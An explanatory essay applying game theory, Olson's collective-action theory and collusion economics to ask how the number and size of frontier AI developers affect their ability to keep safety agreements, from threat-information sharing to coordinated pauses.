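# Group size and the feasibility of safety agreements among frontier AI developers

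## What would AI developers have to agree on, and why might their number matter?

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A safety agreement is an understanding between competing developers to do or refrain from something for the sake of safety, such as running the same tests before releasing a model or pausing a certain line of research. Economists have long studied a problem with such agreements in other industries, which is that all the parties may gain if everyone complies, but each may gain more by breaking the agreement while the rest keep it. They commonly expect a few parties to handle this problem better than many. Only a handful of companies work at the AI frontier, so it matters whether this expectation is sound and whether it applies to them.

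On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints the full text, along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic.

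Support for the letter varied by company. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories from the day of publication, when it held 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. According to a count made that evening using staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The letter is good evidence that many senior researchers think no company can slow down alone. It is much weaker evidence that their employers would keep to an agreement, particularly since, as the Center for American Progress observed, it did not define the mechanisms for pacing.

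### A ladder of agreements

Sharing threat information is the least demanding thing developers could agree to do. A company that catches criminals using its model to write malicious software can tell its rivals what to look for. The company gives up almost nothing, because sharing doesn't slow its own development, and it may benefit when rivals share information in return.

Common testing standards require more from developers, who would have to agree on which dangers to test for and what result counts as a failure. This would take staff time, might delay releases, and would keep developers from choosing tests that make their own models look good. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

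Developers can run a test without having to act on its result. If they agreed on matched safeguards, they would commit to the same protections, such as equally strong defences against model theft or the same restrictions on what a model will help users do. Unlike a test, a safeguard can make the product itself slower, more expensive or less helpful, and customers can move to a competitor that has left it out.

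Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without halting development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that risk prevention needs time to catch up with capabilities. Under the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) compared this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law, and noted that Anthropic was also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) judged the 14 days absurdly inadequate, comparing the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres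 an hour. Although Amodei called the plan an experiment and a first small step, the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 may roughly indicate how much more a company will accept when the same rule binds its competitors.

The most demanding agreement is a coordinated pause, in which several developers stop specified work under shared conditions. Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in June 2026. In response, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines whether antitrust law would permit one. A company that pauses must still pay for staff and data centres, and it may permanently lose its competitive position if a rival secretly continues.

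Amodei has ranked possible agreements between governments in much the same order. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses the most feasible, testing before release harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop their own successors harder still. The harder the agreement, the more a company loses by complying alone and the more a rival gains by cheating. A group of companies' ability to share threat information is therefore weak evidence that a group of the same size could keep to a pause.

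### Two games

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation described in the letter a "classic prisoner's dilemma". That term has a precise meaning, and it may not apply here. In the table below, developers A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are invented, with A's listed first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

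| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. A promise to slow down does not help by itself, because A would want to break it even if it were certain that B would comply. Game theorists call breaking such a promise defection.

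The other game, the stag hunt, is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but can each catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best to slow if B slows and to race if B races. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable, and A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to slow. If A puts that probability at *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2, so slowing is better when *p* exceeds two thirds. With more than two developers, each likewise does best to cooperate if enough of the others do.

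Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave an early and careful statement of this problem for AI companies. They worked at OpenAI at the time. To cooperate, in their usage, is to maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety, and to defect is to let it fall so as to develop faster. They performed the calculation above with letters in place of numbers and drew from it five things that make a company more likely to cooperate:

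- confidence that the others will cooperate too
- a large gain when everyone cooperates
- a small loss from cooperating alone
- a small gain from exploiting others who cooperate
- a heavy loss when everyone defects

Askell and colleagues noted that anything that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse, so it matters which game developers are in. In a stag hunt, it can be enough to give each company good grounds for believing that the others will comply, through inspections or open communication. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that believes this still gains by breaking the agreement, so something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine, a law, or later retaliation. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their two-by-two table does not capture the degrees to which real companies cooperate, or the fact that it may be unclear whether a company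 is living up to an agreement at all.

Whether a developer would hold back if its rival did depends partly on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple model of two parties deciding whether to build a superintelligent AI. Suppose that B holds back. If A builds, it wins a prize worth *W* with probability 1 − *q* and causes a catastrophe that does it harm *D* with probability *q*. If A also holds back, it gets zero. A therefore does better by holding back when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), and above that threshold the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% for someone who thinks the two are equal in size. The formula leaves out the harm of losing the race because A cannot lose to B while B holds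 back, but that harm still gives A a strong reason to build if it suspects that B will.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a related result while assuming much less generous motives. The two firms in their model care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. Each firm continually chooses how fast to develop, anywhere from a full stop to top speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of disaster, and the risk does not shrink as the gap grows. Only racing is stable if the risk is low, and only pacing is stable if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research and more patient firms both widen the range in which pacing can last.

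When the risk of disaster is low, developers may not face a dilemma that an agreement could solve. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both are careful. Leaving disaster aside, they have no reason to want an agreement, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. Over a whole race, two careful players can expect 59 points each. Two unsafe players can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that accumulated risk does not wipe out their winnings, so mutual care is better for both once that risk passes about 13%. Developers who disagree about the danger could therefore believe they are playing different games, and a company that sees Deadlock will not be persuaded by assurances about its rivals.

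The same dispute appears in writing on competition between states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then argues against it, while *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

### Playing more than once

The tables describe a single choice, but developers release new models every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. If one company breaks the agreement, the obvious response is for the others to drop their own restraint, which game theorists call punishment. A company tempted to cheat therefore has to weigh a quick gain against the cooperation it will lose afterwards. Its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. If that number is near 1, the company cares almost as much about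 the next period as about this one, and the threat of punishment can keep it from cheating. If it is near 0, the quick gain outweighs the later loss. The critical discount factor is the lowest value at which a company does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it.

Repetition can therefore make a prisoner's dilemma look more like a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues observed. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that the threat of racing later can support restraint now. Repetition may help less with AI, for two reasons. Punishing a rival by racing adds to a danger that the punisher shares. Askell and colleagues also warned that if progress is very rapid, the contest may be closer to a single round than to a repeated game. A company whose AI systems were speeding up its research might open a lead so large that nobody could punish it later. Repetition may therefore help least in the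 situation that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had in mind, which is where they would most want an agreement.

### Counting the developers

Nearly all of these models have two players. Askell and colleagues left the effect of "how many entities are developing AI" for future work. That number depends partly on whom one counts. OpenAI has said that it is working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026), which makes three. Consumers who sued over an alleged agreement to slow down named four companies, and a White House accord has six signatories. Including Chinese developers and those that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raises the number further. Anthropic's Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI.

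In the stag hunt above, adding developers could make an agreement harder to sustain even if each company is just as trustworthy as before. Suppose that one company racing is enough to spoil the agreement for everyone else, and that each developer is 90% sure that each of the others will comply, independently. With three developers, each sees an 81% chance that both of its rivals will comply. With four the chance is 73%, and with six it is 59%, which is below the two thirds needed to make slowing worthwhile. These assumptions are strong, since companies watch one another and an agreement might survive one small defector.

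Differences in developers' size are the other complication. Economists often measure a market's concentration by its effective number of firms, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. If four developers had shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squares would be 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. One divided by 0.30 is about 3.3, so the market would be as concentrated as one with 3.3 firms of equal size, whereas four equal firms would give exactly 4.

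The measure is designed to give small firms little weight. If ten developers with 1 percent each replaced the 10 percent developer, the raw count would rise from 4 to 13, but the effective number would rise only to 3.4. That may be about right for an agreement on safeguards, because the three large companies would still serve nine customers in ten. It could badly mislead for a pause, because a developer with 1 percent of sales and a model close to the frontier can undo the restraint of all the others. The number that matters for a pause is how many companies have the computing power and skill to continue.

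## Why does collective-action theory expect small groups to cooperate more easily?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people or companies with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and agree on what the group needs. This contradicted an assumption then common across the social sciences. He thought large groups were much less likely to act together than small ones. Most later claims that a few companies can cooperate where many cannot rest on some version of his argument.

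The argument concerns collective goods, which nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has them. Examples include a tax cut for an industry, since companies that never lobbied for it also pay the lower rate, and a lower risk of an AI disaster. Because each member gets the good whether or not it contributes, each would rather leave the contributing to others, which economists call free-riding. Olson pointed out that no major modern state has been able to support itself on voluntary contributions, despite the force of patriotism, and that states therefore tax.

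### Olson's three reasons

A member who acts alone bears the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. If *V* is the value of the good to the whole group, *F* the fraction one member receives and *C* the cost, that member gains by acting alone when *F* × *V* is greater than *C*. Suppose the good is worth 100 to the group and costs 15. With five equal members, each receives 20, so any one of them would gain 5 by acting alone. With ten members, each receives 10 and would lose 5 by acting alone, so nobody does, even though the good is worth more than six times what it costs.

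Even a group that gets the good will usually get too little of it. If a second unit also costs 15 and is worth another 60 to the group, each of five members would receive only 12 from it. No one would buy it, and the group would forgo a net gain of 45. Members of larger groups stop buying sooner because each receives a smaller share of the benefit.

The second reason is that each contribution becomes harder to notice as a group grows. If five members split a cost of 15 and one stops paying, the bill for each of the others rises by a quarter, from 3 to 3.75. In a group of sixteen it rises by about 7%, and in a group of a thousand by a tenth of 1%. Members who notice may stop paying as well, and anyone who foresees that has a reason to keep paying. Olson defined noticeability by what members actually know, so it depends on more than group size, and he granted that a group can improve it by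 publicising who has contributed. Rivals can easily see that an AI developer has released a model, but they may not see a training run inside the company. Six developers could therefore act like a small group on releases and a much larger one on internal research.

The third reason is that larger groups are harder to organise. Members have to find one another, bargain over who does what, and perhaps staff an office before the group obtains anything. If every party must reach an understanding with every other, *n* parties need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 two-party channels.

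| Members | Each one's share of 100 | Would one member pay 15 alone? | Two-party channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | 20.0 | Yes | 10 |
| 6 | 16.7 | Yes | 15 |
| 7 | 14.3 | No | 21 |
| 10 | 10.0 | No | 45 |
| 16 | 6.3 | No | 120 |

The last column probably overstates the difficulty for AI developers. If sixteen companies all dealt with one central office, they would need only sixteen channels, and large groups often organise as federations of small ones for the same reason. Olson noted that organising costs rise in total but need not rise per member. Sixteen companies will likely find it harder to agree on terms than to pay for the meetings.

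### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson classified groups by their members' incentives, and only indirectly by size. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it even if no one else contributes, so the group will presumably get it. An intermediate group has no such member, but is small enough for members to notice whether others are contributing. It needs some coordination to get the good, and may or may not succeed. In a latent group, no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member. Such a group will not get the good without what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that reach members individually, such as a union rule that only members may hold a job.

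A handful of frontier developers looks most like an intermediate group in Olson's theory for any agreement that is burdensome to keep. Olson compared such groups to industries with few firms and thought the outcome indeterminate. His sharp contrast is between a handful of members and a multitude, so it does not distinguish three developers from six. *Collective Action* (Olson, 2008), a later restatement, added that two identical firms have reason to keep bargaining until they reach the best joint outcome, and that the incentive to act together falls steadily as members are added, but it does not give the size of this effect.

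His evidence on groups of this size was also fairly limited. He cited the sociologist John James, who found that subgroups that took action in a large bank averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. But the bank's secretary said the bank kept committees small when it expected action from them, so their size may have reflected their task rather than caused them to act.

### When one member's gain costs the others nothing

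The example above fixes the total value of the good at 100, so each member's share shrinks as the group grows. Many goods instead give each member the same benefit regardless of group size. If that benefit is 20, a group of ten values the good at 200, and any one member would still pay 15.

Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, examined group size within Olson's own framework and found two opposing effects. The first is an income effect. When others supply some of the good, a member is better off and can spend part of what it saves on more of the good, so it cuts its own contribution by less than the others have supplied, and the total rises as members join. The second is a congestion effect, which works the other way because newcomers use up some of the benefit. The total rises with group size for goods that members can share without loss and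 falls for goods that they must divide.

In this invented example, a larger group gives more in total but falls further short of what would be best for its members, so only part of Olson's case survives. Suppose each member has 12 to spend and gives half a unit less for every unit the others give. One member alone gives 6. Two give 4 each, or 8 in total, and five give 2 each, or 10 in total. Members would behave this way if, for example, each one's satisfaction equalled the money it keeps multiplied by the total supply. In that case, everyone would do best if all gave 6, for a total of 12 with two members and 30 with five, so the shortfall grows from 4 to 20.

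Chamberlin disputed only Olson's claim that larger groups get a smaller amount of a collective good. In a footnote in his book, Olson had already allowed that a large group could get a little of a cheap good whose cost stays the same as millions join, but he dismissed the case as "empirically trivial". In *Increasing the Incentives for International Cooperation* (1971), he repeated that, apart from this case, a large group was less likely to get even a minimal amount, because the things large groups want usually cost more than any one member would gain from them. That is a claim about typical costs, and the logic doesn't guarantee that it holds for a safety agreement.

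### A few members who can do the work

Group members also differ in how much they are willing and able to contribute, which can favor larger groups. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) describe computer users at a university who want a connection to an international network, where one user must pay the whole fee. If one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay, a group of 10 has about a 10% chance of containing such a person, a group of 100 has about a 60% chance, and a group of 1,000 is virtually certain to have one. When many users split the cost, a larger group may need fewer contributors. Suppose a program costs $125 and the average user would give $5. If all users would give the same amount, it takes 25 contributors. If a few would give much more than the rest, it takes 15 in a group of 100, nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group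 of 10,000.

Oliver and Marwell granted that Olson is right when the cost of a good rises in proportion to the number who share it. They also set aside his main example, companies restricting output to raise prices, as "hardly the kind of 'collective action' that interests sociologists". That example matters most for AI developers, because a pause also consists of competitors each holding back.

One able member can buy a shared good, such as a network connection, for everybody, but each member has to exercise restraint itself. A larger group of developers is more likely to include one that will draft a testing standard or pay for inspections, but it is also more likely to include one that will cheat, as in a stag hunt with added players.

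When a good requires several contributors, a large group can be less likely to provide it than a small one, even if the large group has more than enough potential contributors. Nöldeke and Peña, in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, modelled identical members who each decide whether to make a fixed, non-refundable contribution. The group gets the good only if enough of them contribute. If the number required is more than one and stays the same, the chance of success falls as the group grows, at least in the best outcome in which all members follow the same strategy, because each member has more people to leave the work to. Oliver and Marwell's result differs because they assumed that each person was willing to contribute a fixed amount, whatever the others did. In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, groups of up to 100 provided a collective good much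 as small groups did, so experiments do not settle the matter in Olson's favour either.

### When effort gets steadily more expensive

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, went further than Chamberlin and showed that a larger group can do better even when its members must divide the prize. In their model, several groups compete for one prize, and each group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Larger groups are more likely to win if a 1% increase in a person's effort raises that person's cost for the next unit of effort by more than 1%.

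Doubling the group halves each member's share of the prize, so each member works less. But if, for example, cost rises with the cube of effort, the next unit of effort costs much less when members work less, so each cuts back by only about 29%. Twice as many people doing 71% as much produce about 41% more effort in total, before anyone responds to the change in the odds. Olson in effect assumed that each unit of effort costs the same as the last, which Esteban and Ray considered unrealistic for people giving up time or companies with limited credit.

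Esteban and Ray also proved that when the prize must be divided, each member of a larger group can expect a lower payoff even though the group wins more often, so a company might prefer to belong to a smaller group. Their main result may not hold when taking part has a fixed cost. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, found that even a small fixed cost makes large groups fail again to provide the good if one member's benefit sufficiently reduces the others'. The contribution each member wants to make shrinks as the group grows, until it no longer justifies the fixed cost.

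The burden of restraint probably does rise steeply for an AI developer, since a week's delay may do it little harm but a year's delay may make it fall behind the frontier. A larger group could therefore help with work that adds up, such as looking for misuse or checking one another's test results. Delay doesn't add up this way, because if six developers each wait for the same week, the frontier moves back by one week, not six.

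### What developers share and what they fight over

Olson distinguished inclusive goods, which members can share with little or no loss, from exclusive goods, where one member's gain is another's loss. Companies lobbying for a tax cut welcome new members, but when the same companies hold down output to raise prices, they want fewer companies in their market. Whether a group is inclusive or exclusive therefore depends on its goal, not on who belongs to it.

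Avoiding a disaster is an inclusive good for developers, because one company can benefit from it without reducing the benefit to another, although each additional company adds another place where an accident could start. Avoiding a public backlash is also mostly inclusive if an accident at one developer would bring harsh regulation on all of them, but less so if customers would leave that developer for its competitors. Market position is exclusive, because a customer or a lead that one developer gains is one that another lacks.

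Chamberlin's result applies to an agreement to share threat information, so more members may well be better. A developer that stays out learns less and takes little from the rest. A pause also has an inclusive benefit, safety, but companies that comply give up market position, which one that doesn't comply can take. It therefore has the problem Olson saw in groups seeking exclusive goods. He thought these groups nearly always need everyone to take part, since a single holdout can keep expanding at the others' expense. He allowed an exception where the holdout's own costs rise steeply as it expands. A developer that cannot get more chips may fit this exception, and then one holdout would weaken the pause without ending it.

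Developers could try to prevent free-riding by promising to pause only if every one of them does. No company could then count on the others to pause if it did not. Olson was pessimistic about such pledges because every member's consent is indispensable, so each can demand most of the gains in return for agreeing. The number of possible holdouts grows with the group, from three among three developers to sixteen among sixteen.

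### Large members carry small ones

In Olson's theory, the largest member of a group can gain less from a shared good than a smaller member does, because the largest member pays for it. For example, four developers might receive 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the benefit from a joint safeguard, such as a system for reporting breaches. Each unit of the safeguard costs 15, and successive units are worth 100, 60, 40 and 20 to the group. The largest developer receives 40, 24 and 16 from the first three units, so it buys all three. It doesn't buy the fourth, which would bring it only 8. The others get the three units free and have no reason to buy another. The largest developer ends up 35 better off after paying 45, while the second largest ends up 60 better off without paying.

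Olson called this a "surprising tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small", and thought it might explain why large countries carry so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. In his theory, the great member is the one with the most at stake in the good, not necessarily the one with the highest sales. Among AI developers, it could be the company that most fears a disaster or has the most to lose from a backlash. Anthropic's 14-day wait fits the pattern of a member that supplies a little of the good alone, and much less than it thinks everyone needs, but it would also fit a company that simply wanted a good reputation.

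The theory therefore gives little reason to expect that rivals will follow a leader's example. They may do less because the leader has done more. The leader cannot easily threaten to withdraw either, because it has the largest stake and would suffer most if the safeguard disappeared. Olson's remedy for large groups, the selective incentive, could give the leader more leverage. For instance, the leader could share its threat reports only with companies that keep to the agreement. This would work less well for a pause, because the main benefit is a lower risk of disaster, which nobody can withhold from a company that breaks the agreement.

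## How does the temptation to break an agreement change as parties are added?

The main threat against a company that breaks a pause is that the others will drop their restraint too. Economists have worked out how strong that threat is for companies that collude to keep prices high. Collusion is explicit if the companies communicate an agreement, and tacit if they only watch and match one another. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, formalised the threat as a trigger strategy, in which each company cooperates as long as all the others have, and after a single defection they all compete as usual forever.

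If a firm that defects gains *G* once and then loses *L* in every later period, a trigger strategy deters defection when the discount factor is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). The effect of adding parties depends on how *G* and *L* change.

### When a defector can take everything

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, starts with firms that have the same costs and sell identical products to customers who buy from the cheapest firm. Suppose that *n* such firms keep to an agreed price and share a profit of 100 each period. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole 100 for one period, and then a price war reduces everyone's profit to zero.

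With two firms, a defector gains 50 now and loses 50 in every later period. With six firms, each one's share is 16.7, so a defector gains 83.3 and loses 16.7 per period. Adding firms therefore makes defection more tempting and cooperation less valuable to each firm. The gain is always *n* − 1 times the per-period loss, so the critical discount factor is (*n* − 1)/*n*. It is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.83 for six. The size of the profit doesn't affect this factor, because the gain and the loss change in proportion to it.

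These thresholds are lower than they may look. Ivaldi and colleagues express them as interest rates. Two firms can keep the agreement if the rate per period is below 100%, three if it is below 50%, and six if it is below 20%. If firms can answer a price cut within a year, ordinary interest rates would allow a fairly large group to collude. The number of firms matters much more when the future is uncertain.

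Meeting the threshold means only that an agreement could hold if everyone expected it to, not that firms will cooperate. Constant competition is also stable, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory is little help in predicting which outcome an industry will reach.

### When a defector can take only part

In many industries, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. A defector that expands its output takes some business from its rivals, but they keep selling, and the extra output lowers the price for everyone. Punishment is also milder, because firms that compete on quantity still earn some profit.

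*An Experimental Test of Tradeoffs between Discount Rates and Number of Firms* (Feinberg, Husted and Waskiewicz, 2017) uses a market of this kind, in which the firms can together earn at most 1,764 per period. With two firms, each earns 882 if both cooperate and 784 if both compete. A firm that defects earns 992 for one period, so it gains 110 and then loses 98 in each later period, which makes the critical discount factor 110/208, or 0.53. With four firms, each earns 441 under cooperation and 282 under competition, and a defector earns 689, so the critical discount factor rises to 248/407, or 0.61. If the four firms competed on price instead, a defector would take the full 1,764.

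More generally, if demand falls linearly with price and the highest joint profit is *M*, each firm earns *M*/*n* by cooperating, 4*M*/(*n* + 1)² by competing and *M*(*n* + 1)²/(4*n*²) by defecting. Putting these into *G*/(*G* + *L*) gives a critical discount factor of (*n* + 1)²/((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*).

| Firms | Critical discount factor, price competition | Critical discount factor, quantity competition |
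|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

An agreement between two firms is slightly harder to sustain when they compete on quantity rather than price, because the milder punishment outweighs the smaller temptation. With three or more firms, it is easier to sustain under quantity competition, and ten firms competing on quantity have the same threshold as four competing on price. One reason is that a larger group has more to lose if cooperation fails. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) point out in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* that adding firms strengthens both the incentive to collude and the incentive to defect. In the market above, cooperation raises each firm's profit by 12.5% when there are two firms and by 56% when there are four.

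In some games, the number of parties does not affect the critical discount factor, which is the minimum weight each party must place on future payoffs for an agreement to hold. *Parabolic Cylinders and Folk Theorems* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2015) studies games in which each rival's action does a party the same harm regardless of what that party does. In one example, an arms race, each country gains from its own weapons, at a cost that rises with the square of the change in its arsenal, and loses from everyone else's. With three countries at the best joint level of disarmament, a defector might gain 2 once and lose 2 in each later period. With six, both figures would be 12.5. The one-time gain equals the loss per period for any number of countries, so the critical discount factor is always 0.5.

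That result assumes that larger groups aim for deeper cuts. If the countries agreed only not to add weapons, the gain from defecting would stay at 0.5, while the later loss would grow with every additional rival that rearmed in response. With the same payoffs, the thresholds would be 0.50 for two countries, 0.25 for three and 0.10 for six. A modest agreement in a game like this therefore becomes easier to keep as parties are added.

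For AI developers, the right comparison depends on what a defector could win. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an experiment comparing people with language models, describes a race in which the company that has progressed furthest wins a final prize, and companies that tie for the lead divide it. Cutting corners once could win a company the whole prize instead of a share, much as a small price cut can win a firm the whole market. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models teams that share the market in proportion to their speed. If all teams were equally fast and one then doubled its speed, its share would rise from a half to two thirds against one rival, and from a sixth to two sevenths against five.

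Winner-take-all competition seems closer to what many developers fear, and the first formula suits it better. But a shortage of chips may keep a defector from serving all the customers it could attract, which would make it more like a firm choosing quantities. The arms race model may better fit an agreement on dangerous uses, where each developer's breach adds to the harm the others suffer.

### An illustration for AI developers

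The formulas also show how much it matters if the race ends soon. Ivaldi and colleagues show that when an innovation might drive out the existing firms in any period, the effect is the same as making those firms less patient, because they must multiply their discount factor by the chance that the market survives. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) gives the version for *n* firms.

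Suppose the contest between AI developers has a 10% chance each quarter of ending for good, after which they gain nothing more from cooperating. Suppose they also discount money by 2% a quarter. Their discount factor is then 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88, and under the first formula up to eight of them could keep an agreement. If the chance of ending is 30%, the discount factor is about 0.69 and the limit is three. These percentages are invented, and the table shows how much the limit depends on them.

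| Chance per quarter that the contest ends | Discount factor | Most parties, price formula | Most parties, quantity formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 8 | 27 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 4 | 12 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 3 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.49 | None | None |

The difference between three developers and six matters only in the middle of this range. Either number could keep an agreement if the contest is likely to last for years, and neither could if it is likely to end within months. The calculation also assumes that the others respond after one quarter. If they took two, the price formula's limit on the number of developers would fall from eight to four at a 10% chance, and at 30% even two developers could not keep an agreement.

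Growth in the industry raises the limit on the number of developers because it makes the future more valuable. If the developers' joint profit grew by 10% a quarter, the limit would rise from eight to 33 at a 10% chance, but only from three to four at a 30% chance. Ivaldi and colleagues caution that growing markets also attract new competitors.

An agreement can change the chance that the contest ends. A pause that worked would slow the contest. If it cut the quarterly chance from 10% to 2%, the limit on the number of parties would rise from eight to 25. Common testing standards would not have this effect, because the contest would continue at nearly full speed. In this one respect, a demanding agreement is easier to keep than a mild one, provided that no developer outside it can end the contest.

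Adding developers could also make the contest end sooner. If each developer had its own 3% chance per quarter of a breakthrough that ended the contest, then under the price formula an agreement could hold among five developers but not six.

### Unequal developers

Both formulas assume identical firms. Under price competition, a firm with a share *s* of the joint profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s*, so the smallest firms are the hardest to keep in an agreement. Four developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent would need at least 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. At a discount factor of 0.88, four equal developers could keep an agreement, but in this group the smallest would defect. Unequal shares therefore make agreement harder. Whether an agreement lasts depends on the smallest share rather than the number of parties, although a larger group is more likely to include a small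 firm.

The others could keep the smallest developer in the agreement by raising its share from 10% to about 12%. Each party needs a share of at least one minus its discount factor, so the agreement can hold only if these minimum shares total no more than 100%. A developer close to running out of money might have a discount factor of 0.4 and so need 60%. Two partners with discount factors of 0.9 could give it that much, since they need only 10% each, but five could leave it only 50%. Each added party therefore leaves less to offer an impatient one.

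For AI developers, the equivalent of a larger share might be permission to catch up. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh examine, the lagging company develops at full speed while the leader waits. The leader accepts this only if safety research is not too far behind the leader's capabilities. Otherwise it would give up too much growth by waiting and stay exposed to disaster for too long, so it keeps racing to preserve its lead.

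Some evidence suggests that laggards are a problem in practice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played a race in pairs, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. This finding came from an exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and its statistical significance depended on which other variables the analysis included. There was clearer evidence that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so.

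An agreement can fail because its weakest party has little to lose, but a strong firm may also be tempted to break it because it has less to fear from punishment. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with lower costs could still profit in a price war that left its rival with no profit. They also report that, as long as the smaller firms together cannot serve the whole market, the critical discount factor equals the largest firm's share of total production capacity, however many small firms there are. By that rule, a developer with 70% of the available computing power would need a discount factor of at least 0.70 whether it had two rivals or ten.

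### Decisive leads and last rounds

A defector may also escape punishment by gaining a lead so large that it keeps the whole profit from then on. If this possibility is added to the price formula with a discount factor of 0.88, an agreement between two developers can survive when the chance of such a lead is no more than about 43%. The limit is 24% for three developers, 15% for four and only about 5% for six. The possibility of a decisive lead makes agreement harder in a group of any size, but much more so in a large one, because each member gives up a smaller share of the profit for a chance at all of it.

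Ivaldi and colleagues discuss two ways a firm in an ordinary industry can gain a lasting lead by breaking an agreement. If customers prefer whatever product most others use, the customers it wins can attract still more, and its rivals cannot stop the process. If firms collude by not building factories, a defector can build a plant that the others then have to accept. In a merger case involving paper makers, an economist found no scope for collusion on capacity when demand was constant and plants never wore out. Where demand grows or plants wear out, firms have to keep building, so rivals get new opportunities to retaliate.

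AI capabilities are like production capacity in that a company cannot easily unlearn how to build a better model. But they go out of date within months, so a defector would normally have to keep defecting to stay ahead. A lead in AI-driven research would be an exception, because it could grow without further defection.

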